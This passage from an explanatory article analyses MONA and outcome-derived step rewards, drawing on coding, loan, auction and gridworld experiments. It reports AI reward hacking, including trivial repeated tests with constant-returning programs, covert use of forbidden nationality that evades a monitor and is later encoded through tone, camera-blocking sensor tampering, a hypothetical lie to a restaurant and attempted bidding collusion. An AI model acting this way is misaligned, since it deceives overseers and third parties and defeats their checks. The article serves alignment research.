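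The bound helps less with language models, because researchers usually define a model's situation as all the text so far, which records every earlier choice. C then equals the whole-sequence factor again, and the bound may require an enormous amount of data. Standard guarantees for process supervision depend on the same factor, so the guarantee for outcome supervision is still no worse, but neither is then of much practical use.

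The polynomial factors can also be large. Because of the H^(3/2) term, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts to keep the same bound, all else equal. This is compatible with the advantage that Lightman and colleagues measured.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the outcome is exactly the sum of the step rewards. The second assumption matters most for safety. It means that step labels and outcomes measure the same reward, so a bad step would lower the total even when the final answer is correct. In practice, an answer check gives such a solution full marks. If an overseer objects to a step that helps the final result, the objection can't be recovered from outcome data, however much is collected.

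Jia and colleagues also examined step rewards computed from outcomes. They proved that the change in expected success after a step, called the *advantage*, is a valid process reward, and that any policy can supply the estimates. Rewarding each step with its Q-value, the expected success after that step, can reward useless steps. If the chance of success stays at 0.9 whatever the policy writes, ten filler sentences receive a total reward of 9.0 under Q-values but zero under advantages.

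### A step checker trained on verdicts

Outcome labels can also train the checker. The method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, gives a language model a finished solution and asks it to write out its reasoning, label every step as right or wrong, and give a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on the verdict, but GRPO applies it to the whole response, so training also reinforces the step labels that accompany correct verdicts.

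Training on only 3,200 labeled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first step that people marked as wrong. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, though it was built on an older model. In an experiment with a sister model, training improved the score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 when it didn't.

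A short calculation shows when this should work. The information about individual steps in the model's reasoning is at least

(uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the verdict that remains even if one knows which steps are right).

Suppose the verdict is a coin flip before the model reasons, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model ends up wrong 10% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the verdict. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right nearly settles whether the answer is right. If knowing the steps leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. For an agent that can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, 0.6 bits might remain. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't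 show that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

Training can also go wrong when the model learns a shortcut to the verdict. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steadily improved at giving verdicts, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. The researchers tested their checkers on finding errors and choosing among finished solutions, so it is unknown how well they would work as a reward in policy training.

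### Which step rewards limit the policy

These methods all give feedback on steps, but they reward different things. In the booking example, the restaurant is nearly full, and the assistant has a 0.4 chance of getting a table. It then falsely tells the restaurant that the guest is a well-known food critic, which raises the chance to 0.7. A step reward computed from outcomes would give the lie 0.3, while a person who read the message and disapproved would give it a low score.

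The outcome-derived reward may even teach the lie faster than plain outcome supervision, which spreads credit for a successful booking over everything the assistant did. A method that better identifies the step that produced the result also reinforces that step more precisely, whether or not anyone would endorse it. MONA therefore excludes approval based on observed outcomes.

The same problem exists on a smaller scale in mathematics. In the 2022 study, the model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right answer, so an estimate from continuations might well have failed to flag the error.

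Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show how closely such step scores depend on what training rewarded. They compare the probability that a model gives to an action before and after reinforcement learning. If the trained model is optimal for its training objective, which includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, then

advantage of the action = β × log(probability after training / probability before training),

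where β is the strength of the penalty. An action that has become twice as likely scores 0.69β. Oh and colleagues used these scores to choose among agents' attempts and to find the step where an attempt failed, and did not train on them. The scores worked well for both purposes. But if training had rewarded lying to restaurants, the lie would have become more likely and would now have a high score.

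Much of this evidence therefore doesn't measure the alignment tax. Gains from outcome-derived step rewards come from better outcome training, so they don't show that a developer can restrict a policy to approved steps without losing capability. Only two of the comparisons, the one with reference solutions and the one with human step labels, used step rewards based on human work. In both, later steps could change the credit an early step received, so neither measures the capability lost by shortening the optimization horizon.

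## Myopic training of language models: the coding and loan experiments

Farquhar and colleagues measured the effect of the horizon directly by training a language model on two tasks, once with ordinary reinforcement learning and once with MONA, using the same rewards both times. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward on both tasks, but its true performance was better on the coding task and close to the best score the rules allowed on the loan task.

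### The two objectives

At every step i, each method trains the policy to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes a certain quantity.

| Method | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)] |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Here sᵢ is the situation the policy faces at step i, r(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward for taking action aᵢ in that situation, and T is the last step. E is the average over everything that might happen afterwards if the policy carries on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They count in full when γ = 1. Optimization is myopic when γ = 0, because only the current reward counts.

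In MONA's objective, rᴵ is the immediate task reward, and rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, which replaces the later rewards.

MONA can lose capability wherever the overseer fails to see that an action is useful. Suppose that phoning a restaurant about allergies earns no reward in itself but raises the chance of a suitable booking, worth 1, from 0.5 to 0.9. In ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1, the average return is 0.9 with the call and 0.5 without it, so the policy learns to call by trial and error. Under MONA, an overseer who expects the call to help might give it an approval of 0.4, and the policy also learns to call. If the overseer thinks the call is pointless and gives it 0, training provides no incentive to call, however well it would have worked.

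Both language model tasks had only two steps. The team gave a single reward for each step, r₁ and r₂, instead of separating immediate reward from approval. They regard r₁ as a form of approval because it concerns preparatory work that affects the final goal only indirectly.

| Method | What the first step maximizes | What the second step maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r₁ + γE[r₂] | r₂ |
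| MONA | r₁ | r₂ |

The two methods differ in one term. To apply MONA, the team let the policy complete both steps, split the record into two one-step episodes and ran the usual training update on each. MONA required no extra labels, since a fixed language model or a program computed every reward and both methods used the same rewards.

A step here is a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens. The reward for a response can reinforce everything in it, so MONA does not restrict planning within a response. On a mathematics problem that takes a single response, MONA would be the same as ordinary outcome training unless the developer split the reasoning into smaller steps.

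### Writing tests, then code

The coding task represents situations where an overseer can't fully judge the work and relies on the agent to help define success. The policy was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It read a short programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then wrote a program, and the computer ran it on those tests.

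A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which stayed fixed throughout, graded the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input suited the problem and its expected output was right, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. These points were then averaged. The average did not measure whether the tests as a group would catch a faulty program (coverage). The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

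A policy can earn more reward under this scheme by writing easy tests. Suppose one policy writes ten varied tests and a buggy 300-character program that passes eight of them. Another writes the same trivial test ten times and a 40-character program that always returns that test's expected answer. The table ignores discounting and some minor formatting rewards. The judge's mark has a weight of 0.1, as in the experiment.

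| Strategy | Weighted mark for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to the tests, ordinary | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests, real attempt | 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One trivial test ten times | 0.10 | 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.10 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning strongly favors the trivial tests, while MONA gives both sets the same credit. Both sets earn full marks from the judge, so increasing the small weight on the judge's mark would raise both by the same amount and wouldn't remove the difference.

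Farquhar and colleagues report that at the start of training, the policy wrote mostly correct but narrow tests, and its programs contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem called for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, both the ordinary version and the MONA version wrote better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary version tested only single words and the empty text, so a program that treated its whole input as one word could pass. The MONA version also tested full sentences, single letters and a text containing only a space.

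By about step 500, the ordinary version was clearly exploiting the reward. For a problem that required sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version's program sorted the list. Later, the ordinary version settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. For a problem about removing duplicates from a list, it tested only the empty list and wrote a program that always returned an empty list.

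The team measured true performance with separate tests that came with the problems but were not used in training. They had 1,149 problems, each with 10 to 20 of these tests, and set aside 500 problems for evaluation. They ran each method with ten random seeds for about 1,500 training steps. Ordinary training earned higher observed reward, but its programs did poorly on the held-out tests, and MONA's did much better. The team reported training curves, not final scores, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

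On this task, MONA performed better than ordinary training on the same flawed reward. But a developer with held-out tests could also stop ordinary training at around step 400, before the exploitation became severe, or use those tests as the reward. Even without held-out tests, a developer who noticed ten identical tests could change the judge's instructions to penalize repetition. The comparison is most relevant to tasks where nobody has a reliable test and the exploit is harder to spot.

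MONA training also gave thorough tests no higher marks than trivial ones, which were easier to get right. In the capitalization example, some of the MONA-trained model's more ambitious tests had the wrong expected output, which would have lowered its mark. Its tests probably stayed useful because the original model already tended to write reasonably varied ones and training didn't push it strongly towards trivial ones. A different starting model or much longer training might have led to worse tests.

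A policy can also cheat within the coding step by checking which test it faces and returning the stored answer. MONA does not prevent this, and Farquhar and colleagues saw their agent do it in some cases. The reward's penalty for each character outweighed the benefit of this strategy, because a program that lists ten answers is long. The same penalty increased the ordinary version's incentive to favor trivial tests, which a very short program can pass. Both effects favored MONA, so its advantage might have been smaller without the penalty.

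### Loan decisions without nationality

In the second task, the policy reviewed invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It first summarized the relevant facts, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only that summary. The rules forbade it from considering the applicant's nationality. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash penalized any direct or indirect mention of nationality in the summary by up to 1 point.

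The team generated the data so that a model would score higher by breaking this rule. They marked each application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these answers at random. They made every applicant whose final answer was "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. The correct decision therefore matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time.

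A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Without nationality, the best policy follows cash flow, because the reversals were random and none of the other details helps to predict them. Its average reward is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

| Basis for the decision | Correct decisions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 100% | 1.0 |
| Cash flow | 70% | 0.4 |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.0 |

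A policy that doesn't use nationality can therefore earn an average of at most 0.4, and using nationality can add up to 0.6. Across five runs per method, ordinary training ended with a nearly perfect score, while MONA reached roughly 0.4. All of that difference was reward that a policy could earn only by using forbidden information, but a developer who looked only at observed reward would conclude that MONA had lost about 60% of the achievable score and 30 percentage points of accuracy.

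A lender that cared only about repayment would still lose the extra 30 points, because nationality predicts repayment in this invented world. But that loss comes from the rule, so any training method that obeyed the rule would have it too. The loss from MONA itself is the gap between its score and the 0.4 limit, which was close to zero.

Both versions learned to avoid the monitor's penalties almost completely, averaging below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the monitor can't account for the difference between them. To test whether nationality affected the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer.

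One applicant was a 38-year-old Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the correct answer was to accept her. Changing her nationality to English doesn't affect the decision of a policy that looks only at cash flow, but a policy that relies entirely on nationality now rejects her, and its reward drops from +1 to −1. Averaged over many applications, the swap should therefore leave the first policy's reward unchanged and lower the second's by 2 points. The ordinary version's reward fell sharply, while the MONA version's stayed about the same. This is good evidence that nationality influenced the ordinary version's decisions, even though the monitor found almost no trace of it in the summaries.

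The team also checked whether the two steps had learned to work together, since MONA is meant to prevent strategies that need more than one step. They gave the policy's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the policy, so the strategy needed little coordination between the steps. Later the policy did much better than the copy, which suggests that its decision step had learned to read the summaries in a way the original model could not.

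With the MONA version's summaries, the untrained copy earned about half as much as the trained policy. If the trained policy earned 0.4, the copy earned roughly 0.2, or 60% correct decisions. Much of MONA's success therefore came from the decision step, where it trains exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

The model had little to learn in the summary step because the monitor scored only mentions of nationality, and the original model rarely mentioned it. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The results were much the same, and the ordinary version still used nationality without mentioning it. The monitor's approval therefore had almost no influence in this task, and the experiment mainly shows what happens when a developer stops the reward for the decision from shaping the summary.

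This was harmless because the original summaries already included income and expenses. If the model had tended to leave out expenses, ordinary training could have taught it to add them, since better summaries would have led to better decisions. MONA could not have taught it this with this monitor, because a summary without expenses would have earned the same score. The overseer would have had to know that expenses matter and reward the model for including them to avoid a real loss of capability.

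### What the two tasks leave unmeasured

The two tasks test MONA where one would expect it to reduce capability only slightly. Each has only two steps, so ordinary training looks ahead just one step further than MONA, and writing sensible tests or a neutral summary takes little foresight. In a task with hundreds of steps, the benefit of an early action may appear only much later, and the overseer's forecasts would have to replace far more of what ordinary training learns from results.

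Farquhar and colleagues say that longer episodes with language models would have been possible, but were too hard to design while keeping the reward hacking easy to see. They studied longer episodes in a simple gridworld instead, without a language model.

The team chose both tasks because a policy could exploit them, and worked hard to make the exploitation appear. This is a reasonable way to test whether MONA prevents reward hacking, but it biases any estimate of how much MONA reduces capability. Ordinary training does badly on true performance when its reward is easy to exploit, so MONA looks better by comparison.

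A third task, which was abandoned, shows how much this choice matters. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the winner of each auction earned the difference between its price limit and the price it paid. Suppose their limits for an item are $10 and $6. If they compete, the first agent wins at about $6 and earns about $4. If the second agrees to stay out, the first can win for a penny and earn $9.99, then stay out of a later auction in return. The team expected the agents to learn this arrangement under ordinary training, which rewards them for the whole series, and to keep competing under MONA.

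The ordinary agents did try to coordinate. Some shared their limits openly, and others signalled them through their opening bids. But they never settled on a stable arrangement and ended up bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues think this was probably because training had to update several agents over much longer episodes. They left the auctions out of their main results and reported them in an appendix as inconclusive. MONA has no such advantage when ordinary training fails to find an exploit. It didn't visibly reduce performance in the auctions either, but ordinary training that fails to learn a profitable strategy is a weak baseline for measuring a reduction.

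The starting point of the coding experiment was also artificial. Gemini 1.5 Flash had already had so much training on similar problems that more would not have improved it. To leave room for improvement, the team instructed the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an "incorrect solution". Without these instructions, the model still learned to exploit the tests under ordinary training but not under MONA, where it learned nothing new.

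MONA's rising score on the held-out tests thus partly reflects a model learning to ignore an instruction to do badly. Recovering an existing skill is probably easier than acquiring a new one. The team warns that the instructions probably changed how the policy explored and learned. The overseer was the same model without those instructions, so it started out much better at the task than the policy. Concern that MONA limits capability centers on the opposite case, in which the policy could find strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

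Most importantly for the alignment tax, neither experiment included an ordinary task with a sound reward. The coding problems could have provided one if the program were scored on the held-out tests during training, with the policy still writing its own tests first as preparation. Trivial tests would then bring no benefit, and under ordinary training the policy could learn which kinds of tests help it write correct programs. Under MONA, it would learn only to write tests that the judge rates highly. Any remaining gap in true performance between the two methods would be a fairly direct measure of the capability lost by shortening the horizon.

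### The developers' own view of the cost

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA gives up observed reward "almost by definition" and may also reduce true performance, depending on which strategies the policy fails to learn. A policy trained this way should not learn harmful plans that nobody understands, but it will also miss excellent plans that nobody understands.

They therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited damage, and that developers could probably still detect reward hacking and correct the reward. They advised better monitoring first. They had developed MONA for much more capable future systems, where people may no longer be able to tell that something has gone wrong.

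They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. The loan experiment had shown that a 2024 model could already learn to evade a monitor. They concluded that developers who use a monitor's score as a training reward should avoid full-horizon reinforcement learning unless those developers can accept a model that hides its reasoning.

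A reader of the team's blog post asked why companies had not already adopted MONA if it improved capability. A member of the team replied that there was not yet much serious reward hacking, let alone hacking over several steps, so most developers would accept the method's drawbacks without getting its benefit. That reply fits the experiments, in which MONA did better on the coding task only because ordinary training had gone wrong.

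Another reader argued that developers who can't see any long-term reward hacking should spend their safety budget on other measures, unless the tax from MONA were tiny. The reply was that developers can measure a problem's effects without identifying the problem. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because this makes programs faster. The programs later fail, and the developer blames bad luck. If the developer then trains an agent with MONA and finds that its code causes fewer failures, the tax is negative even though nobody identified the original problem. This is plausible but hypothetical, and the developer would have to pay for the trial before seeing any benefit.

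The team also wanted tests on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being easy to exploit. They tried some more realistic settings during the project, but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected this to have become easier by the time they published, but the core team had moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue this work.

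### Evidence since January 2025

No later trial of MONA on a language model has been found. The only follow-up experiment found, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), uses the gridworld again.

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor (γ) to 1, and researchers seldom try other values, so comparisons of different horizons are rare. One reason is that many tasks give a single reward at the end. With γ = 0, the policy would then get no training signal for any earlier step. To shorten the horizon this far, a developer also needs a source of step rewards, which approval provides in MONA.

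*ProCredit* (2026) contains a milder version of the comparison. Its method trains agents over many turns and assigns credit to each turn. Giving less weight to later rewards reduced capability on these tasks, more so for larger models. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 1, which gives later rewards full weight, improved task completion by about 3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10 points for one with 9 billion and 13 points for one with 35 billion.

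The explanation in *ProCredit*, however, is that discounted training favors short attempts whether or not the task needs more turns, and this bias has little to do with foresight. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first turn of a successful ten-turn attempt receives 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63 of the final reward, while the first turn of a successful twenty-turn attempt receives 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38. With discounting, attempts were 9% shorter than with ordinary GRPO for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the middle one.

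MONA would not penalize length in this way, because the credit it gives an action doesn't depend on how many turns follow. The discounted agents also had no overseer predicting which early actions would be useful. The losses of 3 to 13 points show that changing the horizon can greatly affect performance on ordinary agent tasks, but they are not an estimate of how much performance MONA would lose there.

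## How planning horizon and overseer quality change the cost

The coding and loan tasks had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues did not vary the quality of the overseer's judgment. They studied longer horizons and weaker overseers in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld in which a simple agent moves around a small board. It involves no language model, so the results show the direction of each effect but not its size in a real system.

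### Two boxes, a hole and a camera

The board is a four-by-four grid with a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes that the agent can push. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera in the bottom right corner points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

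The agent can exploit this reward by pushing one box into the bottom row to block the camera's view. It can then push the other box into the hole without ending the episode, and push the blocking box in afterwards. The team adapted the puzzle from a 2015 blog post by Stuart Armstrong. The puzzle represents cases in which an AI system tampers with the sensors its reward depends on.

The team measured true performance with a separate "ideal reward", which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each additional box. Suppose the intended strategy takes 8 steps and the exploit takes 18.

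| Strategy | Observed reward | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push one box in (8 steps) | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| Block the camera, push both boxes in (18 steps) | 2 − 0.18 = 1.82 | 1 − 1 − 0.18 = −0.18 |
| Never push a box in (50 steps) | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Even an exploit that took all 50 steps would earn 1.50, while a single box earns at most 1. Training over the full horizon therefore favors the exploit however many steps it takes.

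### Optimizing over M steps

An agent with a horizon of one step and no approval can't learn the task, because all its moves carry the same 0.01 penalty unless it is about to push a box into the hole. The team therefore took a policy that was already optimal for the ideal reward and set each move's approval score to the ideal reward this policy would go on to earn from the resulting position. A position three steps from the finish scores 0.97 and one ten steps away scores 0.90, so the agent can learn to move to the position with the highest score.

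In principle, good enough approval eliminates the capability loss from myopia. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent that looks only one step ahead still behaves optimally if the overseer's approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn.

They also describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent counts the real rewards over M steps and relies on approval for everything after that. Counting the present step as the first, it maximizes the expected value of

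r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(M−1) r(sᵢ₊M₋₁, aᵢ₊M₋₁) + approval at the end of the M steps.

With M = 1, this objective is MONA, and with M equal to the episode length, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. A discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, whereas this objective can give nearby rewards full weight and ignore the rest.

Suppose the agent is eight steps from pushing one box in, and its planning horizon M is 5 steps. If it heads for the hole, it loses 0.05 over those five steps and is then three steps from the finish, for a total of −0.05 + 0.97 = 0.92. If it spends the five steps blocking the camera instead, it might then be eleven steps from the intended finish, for a total of −0.05 + 0.89 = 0.84, so it heads for the hole. If M is 18, the whole exploit fits inside the horizon and earns 1.82, so the agent blocks the camera.

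A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety. On its way to the hole, the agent may by chance push a box into the camera's line of sight, and the rest of the exploit may then fit within the horizon of M steps. Rewards beyond the horizon can also indirectly influence the agent when M is greater than 1. If M is 5, the rewards at steps 5 to 9 shape what the agent does at step 5, which affects the reward it earns for its choice at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect this influence to be milder than full-horizon optimization, but say it is hard to predict.

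A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In their three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The one-step agent picks the better path because 1 is more than −1. The two-step agent picks the worse path because its first two rewards add up to 9, compared with −9 on the better path.

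### Longer horizons and noisier approval

The team varied M from 1 to 50. For each M, they used value iteration, which calculates how good each position is by working backwards from the end of the horizon. They then recorded how often, across different starting positions, the agent failed, pushed in one box as intended, or exploited the camera.

The one-step agent did not learn the exploit when approval was perfect. Exploitation became more common as the horizon grew. A longer horizon added risk and little benefit here, because the approval already reflected all the foresight the task required.

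The team added random noise to the approval scores to imitate a less reliable overseer. The one-step agent then behaved as intended less consistently, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with heavy noise, the team found a horizon at which the agent did well without exploiting the camera.

Noise hurts a one-step agent so much because the true approval scores it compares are close together. A move towards the goal leaves the agent two steps closer than a move away from it, but its true approval score is only 0.02 higher. The heaviest noise the team describes has a standard deviation of 0.9. If each score has its own independent error, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.27, and the agent picks the better move about 51% of the time. An agent with a longer horizon can reach the real reward of 1 for a box, which has no noise.

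An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it exploited the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval did. This is probably because noise gives some positions high scores by accident, including ones where a box blocks the camera. A developer with a very poor overseer may therefore be safer with no forecasts, if the task is short enough to learn without them.

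The longest safe horizon depends on how hard the exploit is. In another version, the team used four semi-translucent boxes and varied whether the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. When the agent needed more boxes, exploitation appeared only at longer horizons. On larger boards, the intended task and the exploit both took more steps, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

In the example with 8 and 18 steps, a horizon of about 10 would be long enough to reach the hole without help from approval but too short for the full exploit. Outside a gridworld, a developer doesn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes and has to guess cautiously. If the useful work takes longer than the exploit, no such horizon exists, and the agent has to rely on approval to do the work safely.

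The noise in this experiment was also less harmful than a real overseer's errors. It was random and unrelated to the exploit, whereas people tend to repeat their mistakes, which an agent can learn to take advantage of.

### Why a poor forecast calls for a longer horizon

Earlier theoretical work gives a more general account. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method with nearly the same form as MONA, although they wanted to speed up learning and were not concerned with safety. Their agent has a heuristic h, a guess at the future reward available from each situation. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent relies on its own experience instead of the guess:

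new reward = r + (1 − λ) γ × (expected h of the next situation), new discount factor = λγ.

With λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything beyond that, as in MONA. With λ = 1, it ignores the heuristic and solves the original problem.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the final policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is the sum of two parts. The *regret* is what the agent loses because it has not fully solved the easier, short-horizon problem. The *bias* is what it loses because the heuristic led it to solve a slightly different problem. If the heuristic is never off by more than ε, the bias is at most

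(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)² × ε.

For γ = 0.9, this limit is 100ε at λ = 0, about 30ε at λ = 0.5 and about 3.6ε at λ = 0.9. These are worst-case values, but they match the pattern in the gridworld, where a less accurate overseer required a longer horizon.

Adding the same amount to every situation's score changes neither the regret nor the bias. An overseer who is equally overoptimistic about every situation is therefore as useful as an accurate one, because usefulness depends on how the overseer ranks the options.

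In one example from Cheng and colleagues, an agent starts near the left end of a ten-square corridor. A small reward lies close by on the left, but the best policy goes right and accepts a penalty on the way. They compared two heuristics, which scored each square by what a short-sighted policy or a randomly moving policy would earn from there. The random policy earned less than the short-sighted one from the starting square, but its heuristic was better because the scores rose and fell along the corridor in the same way as the true values. With that heuristic, the agent found the best policy at λ = 0.5 or less, while the other heuristic still misled it at λ = 0.5. An overseer can therefore give useful approval without being good at a task, as long as it knows which situations are more promising.

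The regret can make a shorter horizon the more capable choice when training is limited. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, and it usually learned faster than the standard algorithm. On one, a hopping robot, performance dropped when they raised λ above 0.98. This would count as a negative alignment tax if the heuristic were safe, but for this robot they had fitted it to the rewards that earlier policies earned, which MONA does not allow. The method also normally raises λ towards 1 during training, so the agent ends up optimizing over the full horizon again.

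### Training a neural network, and learning the overseer

Value iteration works only when a computer can list every position, so the team also trained neural networks in Camera Dropbox with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They released the results of ten trials per method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by independent researcher Nathan Heath (March 2026), gives the final rates from that release.

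| Training | Exploited the camera | Intended behavior | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The network trained with MONA reliably did the job here, with no visible loss in true performance. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to a network that always exploited the camera, and it unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, not just whether the agent discovers the exploit.

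However, the perfect approval came from a policy that had already solved the task under the ideal reward. A developer with that reward could use it for ordinary training. The result shows that a network can follow good approval, but not how much MONA reduces capability when the overseer has to work out which moves are good.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled attempts, each using the time, the position and the move as inputs. One estimated the probability that an attempt would end in the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it would end in the exploit. He set a move's approval to the first estimate minus the second, so a move with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 would get an approval of 0.5.

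His best run with a learned overseer produced no exploitation, but the agent performed the intended behavior in only 11.9% of attempts. Its average ideal reward was −0.363. An attempt that runs out of time scores −0.50, so this average is consistent with an agent that mostly wandered until the episode ended.

Heath plausibly attributes the low figure to insufficient training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. At up to 50 steps per attempt, that is roughly 31 full-length attempts, compared with at least 20,000. Few networks would learn to push a box around a board in 31 attempts, regardless of the approval they received.

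The weak classifiers could also be responsible. The sweep included budgets of up to 3,072 steps, but the best result came at 1,536, so more training did not clearly help within that range. Most settings had only one run, though, so the ranking could be due to chance. A run with perfect approval and the same 1,536 steps would separate the two explanations. The short training would be responsible if that run also ended near 12%, and the weak classifiers would be if it did much better.

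The absence of exploitation means little for the same reason. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can rarely push one box into the hole can't block a camera and push in two. The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% therefore doesn't measure how much an imperfect overseer reduces performance, and the lack of exploitation isn't evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

Even with longer training, this design would need someone to label attempts as intended or exploiting before the classifiers could learn the difference, but MONA is meant for cases in which nobody recognizes the exploit.

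### Six ways to construct approval

The classifiers learned from how attempts ended, so their approval included information about outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree and list six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
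| The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Rejects good plans that the overseer does not understand |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | The forecaster may predict a high reward without saying that it comes from an exploit |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result becomes the approval | The agent can steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
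| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Prevents only exploits that rely on something missing from the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates the approval from the final reward as ordinary training would | Prevents nothing, because this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The booking assistant might find a restaurant's ingredient list in Portuguese, which the overseer can't read. The overseer would see no use for the list if they imagined finishing the booking alone, but would approve if they forecast what the assistant could do with it, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect such forecasts to be the right choice in many cases, and they count the approval in their coding and loan experiments as an example.

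A stronger forecaster allows more ambitious plans, but its interests may differ from the overseer's. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality. They would correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

In mathematics, researchers can compute step rewards by sampling continuations. These rewards belong near the bottom of the table because the policy itself finishes the solution and a program checks the answer.

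### What outcomes add and what they let back in

Moving down the table should recover more of the reward lost under MONA. Suppose phoning restaurants in mid-afternoon works better because the kitchen is quiet. An overseer who doesn't know this wouldn't reward the timing, but approval based on simulated bookings would. The same simulations would also reward the assistant's earlier lie that its guest is a food critic, because results alone don't show whether a method everyone overlooked is good or bad.

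Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a variant of the loan experiment. As before, the policy summarized an application without mentioning nationality. A frozen copy of the model then read the summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The training was still myopic, and the policy could not coordinate with its own later step, because the copy never changed.

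The exploit still came back when the policy learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and the copy responded to that tone without being trained to. Swapping the nationality in an application changed the decision.

An example from ordinary training shows how subtle such a signal can be. The summary for the Welsh teacher, whose income barely exceeded her expenses, included the phrase "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the team changed her nationality to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income and that the margin needed careful consideration. Both summaries use the same figures, and neither mentions nationality.

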